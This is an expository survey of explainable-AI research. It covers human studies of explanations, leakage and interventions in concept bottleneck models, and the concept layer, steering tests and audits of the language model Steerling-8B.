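In both studies, the differences between the three kinds of help were too small to rule out chance. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the features and couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction. In the sparrow study, the gain came from using the controls. About a third of the people who could change features never did, and the rest reached 86% accuracy. The people who used the controls may have been more motivated to begin with, although leaving out people who never changed a feature made no such difference in the email study.

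Neither Bogani's team nor Kruschel's included a group that saw post-hoc explanations, so their results can't show which kind works better. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) makes a partial comparison by testing a display of named features with and without heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Those who saw only the features were right 75% of the time and those who also saw heat maps 82%, but with so few clinicians the difference could be due to chance. In a larger study of 104 people playing blackjack, named features improved play compared with the model's advice alone.

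In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved decisions only slightly over AI advice without them. The type of explanation, whether attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples, made no significant difference. Studies at greater risk of bias reported larger gains.

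Experiments differ on whether explanations make people trust AI too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, and people overruled bad advice about as often as before. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and accuracy didn't improve. Some people barely look at explanations, and the vast majority of participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did not read every one in detail.

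### Clinicians, and almost no auditors

None of these experiments tested bank validators, regulators or other professional auditors, the people most likely to read a model to find its faults. There is more evidence about clinicians, but the studies are small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes studies with 12 radiographers, 12 radiology residents and 16 medical professionals.

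*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each scan with scans from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and 14.3 with the explanations, though the second drop could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit.

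The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. Explanations didn't significantly change how often they relied on the model appropriately, by following it when it was more accurate than they were and ignoring it when it was less accurate.

Explanations have helped other clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. In that study, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

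### Why ratings are a poor measure

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they found it clear, helpful or trustworthy, but few papers do even that. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers reported any kind of human study.

People can rate explanations highly without having seen any. After the blackjack games, Furby and colleagues asked all participants to rate the quality of the explanations from 0 to 1. People who had used the accurate model without explanations gave an average of 0.74, the same as some of the groups that had seen explanations. The highest average for any group was 0.78.

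A company that chooses a display by users' ratings can also end up with the one that leads to more errors. In Bogani's sparrow study, people who actively changed features were more accurate than those who saw only predictions, but they rated the model lower on whether it could beat a novice. They had probably seen more of its mistakes.

Confidence can also be misleading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident while their accuracy stayed at about 49%. People who miss an error don't know they missed it, so they can't take it into account when they rate the explanation.

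Nicolson's results are an exception, because the clinicians who called the explanations helpful were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved. This suggests that ratings are sometimes informative, but ten participants is thin evidence, and the researchers note that earlier work found no such link.

Task-based measures record what people do with an explanation, but they are informative only if the researcher separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Someone who always follows a model that is right about 80% of the time will also score about 80%, without catching any errors. In Bogani's email study, showing people the features raised their overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, but raised it by 13 points on the cases the model got wrong.

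The results also depend on the task. The people who best predicted the apartment model's output were not the best at correcting it, so testing prediction alone would have made the visible two-feature formula look like a clear success. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an example of highlights that are random but useful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging models that explain by comparison with examples, therefore recommends separate tests of whether an explanation is faithful, whether it makes clinical sense and whether it improves clinicians' decisions. It found no study that had done all three.

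## Recognising birds and grading X-rays through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* classifies an image in two steps. First, a network estimates a fixed list of named concepts from the image, such as whether a bird's wing is red. Then a second model, usually much smaller, predicts the label from those estimates alone. The concepts are named axes, and the estimates are the image's positions on them. The models that helped people sort emails and sparrows in the experiments by Bogani's team worked this way.

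### Two stages, two losses

The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which revived an older idea and showed how to build it into any neural network. The model is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g is the network that estimates the concepts, f is the model that turns them into a label, and ŷ is the predicted label. Training requires images that people have labelled twice, with the true concepts c and the true label y. The *concept loss* L_C(g(x), c) measures how far the estimates are from the true concepts. The *task loss* L_Y(f(g(x)), y) measures how wrong the final prediction is. Developers can combine them in three ways:

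- **Independent** training teaches g from the images and f from the true concept labels, so f never encounters g's estimates until the model is in use.
- **Sequential** training teaches g first, freezes it, and then teaches f from g's estimates, which lets f adapt to g's errors.
- **Joint** training teaches both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

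As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary neural network with names attached to one of its layers.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to recognise 200 bird species in the CUB dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade knee arthritis in X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

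| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no concept layer, so the researchers trained simple linear models to read the concepts from its internal activity. These linear models made nearly three times as many mistakes as the concept models. At the time, the results suggested that a network could use human concepts with little or no loss of accuracy.

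The design also lets a person correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can set that value to "absent" and rerun f. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing g's estimates with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, so this is an estimate of what perfect corrections would achieve.

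Correcting the concepts in a joint X-ray model with a very small λ made it slightly worse. For birds, f received unbounded scores in the sequential and joint models, so "yes" and "no" had no obvious numerical values. The researchers used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

### A red wing at 0.51 and at 0.99

Suppose two invented species of finch both have red wings. The ruby finch has a large bright patch and the dusk finch a small dull one. The network g gives "red wing" a value of 0.99 for ruby finches and 0.51 for dusk finches. Both values count as "yes", so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. But f can classify every bird correctly by predicting "ruby" when the value is above 0.75 and "dusk" when it is below.

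"This is a dusk finch because it has a red wing" would be a poor explanation, since ruby finches have red wings too. The species prediction depends on the size and brightness of the patch, which the name "red wing" doesn't mention, a problem called leakage. Leakage also means that correcting a concept's value can make the species prediction wrong. A birdwatcher who sees a value of 0.51 for an obviously red wing and changes it to 1 will turn a correct "dusk" into an incorrect "ruby".

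*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that leakage can occur even if g learns nothing about the final task. The researchers removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained g on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer was always "no", so the concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only g's two probabilities was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability for "is a four" depends on how far an image is from the border between "four" and "not four", and that distance differs between, say, a nine and a one.

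*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of X-ray models limited to a single concept. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while joint models that estimated the same concept from the X-ray had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. An estimate of bone spurs, for example, can predict the grade better than their true value only if it also contains other information.

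Margeloiu and colleagues found that independent and sequential training gave results much closer to those from the true concepts, and suggested that only independent training might work as intended. The digit experiment used sequential training, so training g separately isn't enough. Independent training also has the advantage that f learns from zeros and ones, so it can't learn what the difference between 0.51 and 0.99 means.

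Rounding g's estimates to yes or no has a similar effect. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with the unrounded values and fell to about 50% with rounded ones. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about an image, because the combination of answers can identify the image even when each answer reveals little.

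### Measuring leakage

Most measures of leakage use *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which learning a reduces someone's uncertainty about b. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this formula:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's value for a concept, c is the true value, y is the final label and H(y) is the uncertainty about y before either value is known. With equal numbers of ruby and dusk finches, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "red wing" is the same for both, so it provides 0 bits of information about the species. The model's value identifies the species, so it provides 1 bit. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts to detect, for example, a "wing" value that also carries information about the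 beak.

Moreau and colleagues studied a model that sorted news articles by their text and photographs, and found that badly detected concepts leaked more about the article's category than well-detected ones. The formula misses a leak when a value loses some information about its own concept and gains an equal amount from elsewhere, because the subtraction then gives zero. It also doesn't count information that doesn't help predict the final label, as gender in a "sports" variable might not.

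*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) measures leakage about particular facts that aren't on the concept list. The researchers train one small network to predict such a fact from the true concepts, and another to predict it from those concepts plus the model's values. The leakage is the share of the uncertainty that the extra values remove. In artificial scenes, a concept model's values removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, and 21% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

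The paper's title refers to the training losses. The concept loss trains each value to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. A single value could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss. Training therefore doesn't limit the information passing through the layer, although the name "bottleneck" suggests that it does.

Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss, which pulls each value towards a target that depends only on the true concept, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Both finches would then get a "red wing" value close to 3. How much accuracy falls depends on how much the model relied on leakage. In one artificial dataset, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that didn't include the shape. An ordinary concept model was right 99.9% of the time, and the strongest version of the new loss reduced this to 24.9%. On birds,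 accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers don't regard the lower accuracy as a drawback, because the concepts never justified the higher figure.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" isn't on the list, a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper argues that because people want accurate models, developers should allow leakage and control where the extra information goes.

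On this view, leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the unnamed part of the model contains all the information in the image that helps predict the label but isn't captured by the named concepts. *Localisation* means that the information about each concept stays in the value that a person would correct. For the finches, the brightness of the patch would go into a separate, unnamed number. Setting "red wing" to 1 would not change that number, and the prediction would stay "dusk".

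Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a bird model with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. The part of the output that comes from the unnamed numbers is called the *residual*. The model could ignore the named concepts, so training also minimises the task loss it would have if someone had corrected every concept. This model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts and no unnamed numbers. It recognised the concepts about as well as the other model did, and its accuracy rose as the researchers corrected its concept predictions.

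The two models also seemed to use the concepts in the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting points.

That comparison leaves out the hundreds of smaller weights. About 26 percentage points of accuracy did not come from the 22 named concepts, so a list of five concepts can be true and still omit what decided a particular case. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful, and points out that the model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate. That trade-off is reasonable for identifying birds, but a loan applicant may well want to contest the unnamed part of the decision.

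### When a correct correction makes the prediction worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing a wrong concept with the right one can increase the average error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The model f was trained on g's values, including their errors, together with the unnamed numbers. Correcting a concept without changing the unnamed numbers may therefore give f a combination that never occurred in training.

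Correcting a model's mistake can make its score wrong, even if the model uses no unnamed numbers. Suppose a model adds 2 points for a red wing and subtracts 2 for a hooked beak, and detects both on a bird that has neither. The errors cancel, giving the correct score of 0. If a birdwatcher corrects only the wing, the score falls to −2. Correcting the beak as well brings it back to 0.

People rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on the bird photographs. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts each, trained models on each list, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, the models were better on average once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average task loss was at some point higher than it had been with no corrections. The researchers then added a penalty for any single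 correction that increases the loss, and the share of such orders fell to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The harm was mostly small. An order counts as harmful if it causes even a slight increase. The penalty cut the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what mattered for the task.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga, also an author of the later paper, had already written that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on f. Verghese and colleagues mainly show that training for the case where someone corrects every concept isn't enough when people correct only a few.

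Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to fix the mismatch by updating the unnamed numbers too. Their model estimates how the concepts and the unnamed numbers vary together. With one of each, the rule is

change in the unnamed number = (covariance ÷ variance of the concept score) × correction

If a concept score has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with an unnamed number, a correction that raises the score by 3 raises the unnamed number by 1.5. In the reported results, this design is more accurate than competing designs when the concept list is incomplete, and corrections still work.

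### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Marcou and colleagues treat the usual 112 bird concepts as complete because the concept labels predict the species perfectly. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier given the same 112 concepts identifies the species correctly only 37.5% of the time. Both statements are true because they refer to different labels.

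Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote. If most photographs of a species showed black wings, every photograph of that species got the label "black wings", even if the wings were hidden. The 112 labels therefore identify the species, since all its photographs share them. Saralajew and colleagues used the original labels, which describe what one annotator saw in each photograph. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs.

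This changes the meaning of the 2020 results, because a model that reported only what was visible would score about 82% against the majority labels. To score around 97%, a model must also use the bird's general appearance to infer concepts that nobody can see in the photograph. Rounding the concept scores barely reduces this leakage. A linear classifier could recover the species 69.0% of the time from a joint model's original scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones.

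Almudévar and colleagues found little leakage on birds, about 4% by their measure, possibly because it counts only information beyond the true concept labels. If those labels nearly identify the species, little remains to leak.

To find out where the species information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. They trained the restricted models on the concepts alone, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

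| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy is close to what the original labels support. Joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

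A model that relies on small patches can still use the wrong part of the bird. With the majority labels, the patch used for a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but the patch used for a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time. The model was often using the head instead, which is a good clue to the species and therefore to all 112 labels. Training on the original labels brought the two figures closer together, at 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

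A concept model that relies only on its named concepts could score above 37.5%, because the annotators made mistakes and a photograph shows shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses. The smaller patches also required a different network, which may have affected accuracy in other ways. Some of the gap between 37.5% and 72% may therefore be legitimate, but a developer would have to show that before attributing it to the concepts.

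### Fitting concepts to a finished network

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and many organisations already have a trained network. A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* keeps that network fixed, adds a small layer that turns its internal activity into named concepts, and trains a new classifier on them. The final decision is based on named axes, but the underlying network was trained without them. The concept labels come either from a separate collection of images or from a vision-language model, a program that can estimate whether a phrase fits a picture.

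Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's internal activity. On a standard set of everyday photographs, these combinations gave nearly the same accuracy as an equal number of named concepts. With enough random combinations, the classifier can recover the original activity, much as ten equations can be solved for ten unknowns, and make the same decisions as the original network. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the names mean anything.

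The study distinguishes leakage from a more basic fault, a wrongly measured concept. A "striped" value leaks if it carries information beyond stripes, even if it tracks stripes perfectly. It is wrongly measured if it doesn't track stripes in the images at hand. Either fault can occur without the other, and each makes the name misleading.

To detect wrongly measured concepts, the researchers used artificial pictures of objects such as red striped squares, for which they knew every true concept. They compared two ways of using the concept values to choose one of 36 classes. One was a classifier trained on the values, which could adapt to their errors. The other was the rule that gives the correct class from the true concepts, which works only if each value measures the concept it is named after.

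| Source of the concept labels | Correct concepts | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures that look different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures are visible in the trained classifier. The random errors did almost no damage because they averaged out, but systematic errors don't average out, for example when a labelling program reports a boat wherever there is water.

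The last row shows that even concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the artificial shapes at all. Each picture lacks most of the concepts, so a labeller that marks nearly every concept absent would usually be right, which probably explains the 85% concept accuracy.

### Checking a named axis

An auditor can start by comparing the model's concept scores with labels for what is visible in each image. The "yes" and "no" cases should be counted separately, because a model that always answers "no" for a rare concept will be right most of the time. The auditor can also fit a simple classifier to the concept scores alone and compare its accuracy with the full model's. Saralajew and colleagues did this for a *concept embedding model*, which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as the score that users see. With the original labels, the full model was right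 67.5% of the time and the classifier 52.2%. The difference suggests that the model uses information that isn't in the scores users see.

The auditor should test corrections separately from accuracy, because Koh and colleagues found that X-ray models with similar accuracy could respond quite differently to them. They also found that a linear f benefited less from corrections than a small neural network did, but couldn't explain why. The test should correct a few concepts at a time, in the order that users would, and count the predictions that get worse as well as those that improve. If a correction turns a right answer into a wrong one, as with the dusk finch, the auditor has good reason to look for leakage.

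For images, the auditor should also check whether each concept's value depends on the right region. Margeloiu and colleagues produced heat maps in which "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, but they doubted whether heat maps suit these models. The auditor can test this more directly by blurring the relevant part and rerunning the model, but should also blur a random area for comparison. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept named, the concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would have shown almost no reason for the change.

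The last check is to test the model on changed data. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the concept models 48 to 50%. The concept models also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs. An auditor who has no concept labels for the new images can still train a classifier to tell them from the old ones using the network's internal activity. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests on artificial pictures, the easier it was to tell two sets apart, the more errors the concept layer made when it moved from one to the other, with a correlation above 0.9.

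## Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts

A bird classifier can manage with 112 named concepts because it only has to recognise birds. A language model may have to write about anything, so its concept layer needs a much longer list. At each step, the model scores every *token* in its vocabulary, meaning every word or piece of a word it could write next, and tokens with higher scores are more likely.

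The company Guide Labs built a layer of 33,732 named concepts for Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues describe it in the Guide Labs paper that separates causal from semantic faithfulness. Guide Labs also runs a product called Clarity on the model, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### Named dimensions before Steerling

Word embeddings, which language software used widely in the 2010s, represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers. In 2018 Lütfi Kerem Şenel and colleagues measured how well the dimensions of embeddings matched 110 categories of words. They then changed the training so that words related to a chosen concept got high values on a dimension reserved for it. This produces named axes, but every word has one fixed position, so "bank" gets the same values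 whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

Concept layers for whole language models are more recent. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built one in 2025 with concepts that ChatGPT had proposed for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into sport and business. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to add layers of named concepts to an existing model, with the concepts chosen automatically and no extra parameters to train. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that incomplete concept lists often reduce language models' accuracy too. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should build concepts into language models instead of searching for them after training. Steerling's developers took this approach from the start of training.

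### Where the concepts came from

Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short passages. A language model from the company Mistral then tagged each passage. For example, it tagged one about the video game Pokémon with "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "explanatory". The model produced 14 million different tags, which a program grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Almost all of the final 33,732 concepts are topics, but the list also includes about 80 tones of voice and 38 kinds of demographic reference.

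A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Its labels apply to whole passages, so Steerling has to learn which words express a concept. If it gives "football" a value of 0.5 at one token and 0.2 at another, the chance that the concept occurs at least once is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Training raises this probability if the passage has the label "football".

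Many of the labels are loose. Another language model rated how well they fitted the passage on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. A 3 meant the concept was reasonably connected with the text, and a 2 meant the connection was minimal. The researchers counted scores of 2 or higher as a success because they preferred loose labels to missing ones.

They also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but not the label itself. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, and judged the list borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, while the names of similar but wrong concepts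 scored 2.72 or less. So the names seem to suit the passages at least as well as human ones would. The study tested only the library, so it doesn't show whether Steerling's value for "football" responds to football.

### Splitting a word's score

At each position in the text, Steerling's main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. In an ordinary language model, the output layer scores each token y by multiplying h, number by number, by the token's own list, W_y, and adding up the products. Steerling has a concept layer between the main network and this scoring step. The layer gives each named concept c a value k_c between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction K_c, a list of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each direction by its concept's value and adds up the results. It does the same for about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which had no labels in training. The residual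 is what remains of h after subtracting both sums.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of token y splits exactly:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y), with φ_c(y) = k_c × (K_c · W_y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, ρ(y) is the contribution of the residual, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum also includes the discovered concepts. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

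Suppose the text so far is "The ball flew into the", and the model is choosing between "net" and "lake". This example uses invented numbers and only three concepts.

| Part | Value | Contribution to "net" | Contribution to "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fishing | 0.2 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Informal tone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
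| Residual | – | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Score | – | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so "net" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "lake". Without the football concept, "net" would score 1.4 and "lake" 2.1, making "net" about half as likely as "lake". We can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

The layer subtracts the concepts from h to get the residual and then adds them back, as a diagram of Steerling in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows. The split is therefore exact, and in normal use the output layer receives the original h whatever the concepts are. The sum would still be exact if the football concept had a random direction. The prediction for "net" holds only if the residual stays at 0.6 when someone removes football. If the layer recalculated it, the residual would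 rise to 4.2 and the score would still be 5.0.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual, in which the output layer receives only the concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs and kept the residual because the model performed noticeably better with it. They randomly blank part of the residual during training to reduce Steerling's reliance on it.

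### Five conditions for a readable model

An exact sum is therefore not enough. Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that an explanation should meet:

1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation help to compute the output. The football value does, but the output of a separate program that guesses the topic from h doesn't.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation correctly predicts what an intervention will do, within a stated tolerance. If the table implies that "net" will drop to 1.4, the score should drop to 1.4.
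3. *Validity*: training has prepared the model for the intervention. Lowering football from 0.9 to 0.3 is fine if the model has often met such values, while raising it to 50 isn't.
4. *Interpretation*: the name correctly describes what the variable encodes. A "football" value that also rises for basketball fails.
5. *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest. In the example, the concepts supply 4.4 of the 5 points for "net", or 88%.

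The first three make up causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. The earlier "sports" variable, which also encodes gender, meets the first three but fails the fourth. Suppose its value is 0.9 in match reports about men and 0.5 in otherwise identical reports about women, and each unit adds 2 points to the score of "he". In a report about men, "sports" then contributes 1.8 points. The model uses the variable, removing it lowers the score by exactly 1.8, and such values are common in training. But 0.8 of the 1.8 points arise only because the players are men, and the explanation attributes them to sports.

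Coverage doesn't detect this kind of leakage either. The leakage may even raise coverage, because information that leaks into "sports" no longer has to pass through the residual.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues gave the output layer the true labels instead of the model's own concept values during training, every time at first, about half the time later, and not at all by the end of the second training stage. None of their four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage within a named concept. In the closest one, a language model rates how well the tokens that a concept boosts most match its name, and the average rating is 3.77 out of 5. A "sports" value that also carried information about gender could still boost "team" and "match" and be rated 5.

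*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training the values to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection is too strong as stated, because the concepts enter the sum. But the layer adds back whatever it subtracts, so someone has to test how much the model depends on the concepts.

### How much passes through the concepts

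Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the absolute values of the named, discovered and residual contributions and calculating each one's share of the total. Named and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% and the residual for 12.4%. In a later version trained to follow instructions, the shares are 89.3% and 10.7%.

These figures combine named and discovered concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report a separate share for the named ones. This matters because there are three times as many discovered concepts as named ones, and people name the discovered ones only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) includes discovered concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word for "you" in six languages. These names are post-hoc explanations, even though the concepts are part of the computation.

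Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the named concepts add 10 points to a score, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the score is 2. Coverage is 19/20, or 95%, but the residual's 1 point is half the score.

A better test is to remove the residual and run the model again. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this has only a small effect on scores on several benchmarks. That suggests the concepts together provide most of the information needed for those benchmarks, but the test doesn't separate the named concepts from the discovered ones either.

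### Turning concepts up and down

If a concept's name is right, strengthening the concept should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding a concept's direction to the main network's activity while the model was writing. A language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept came through and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

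| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First training stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First training stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second training stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering works, but at the first stage describing the concept in the prompt gave a better combined result, and about a third of the concepts didn't respond to steering at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, because nobody had added a concept's direction to the network during training. In the second stage they trained Steerling to respond to such additions and to write words typical of the concept.

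That improved the scores, but it makes the test weaker evidence about the names. The model was trained to write football words when someone injects "football", which doesn't show what the football value encodes without steering. The exact sum also doesn't predict the effect of this kind of steering, because the added direction passes through several layers of the main network before it reaches the concepts.

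Removing a concept can also have side effects. A concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting all its contributions raises the scores it had lowered. When the researchers removed the academic publishing concept this way, the model started to favour unrelated words such as "breakpoints". They now subtract only the positive contributions.

### An outside test in medicine

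Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use Steerling's concepts to correct medical mistakes. They gave the model 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and changed their values. The table shows the results of setting these values to zero in the cases that physicians wrote.

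| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. Raising the relevant values to the levels typical of correctly detected hazards didn't help much either, with 19 corrections and 24 losses.

This counts against the idea that users can fix errors by editing named concepts, but it was a hard test. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart to begin with. The version available at the time hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also take it as a sign of weak influence that 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01. That leaves about 27 concepts per case, though, and a model that uses at most 32 at a time should look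 roughly like this. (They describe the whole library as medical, but only 8% of the concepts are.)

Outsiders can run other tests because the model is public. However, Guide Labs didn't release the training code, so outsiders can't easily retrain Steerling without one of its components to see what that component does.

### What the names cost in accuracy

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues compare it with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores for the base models, then for the versions trained to follow instructions, which were scored on different tests.

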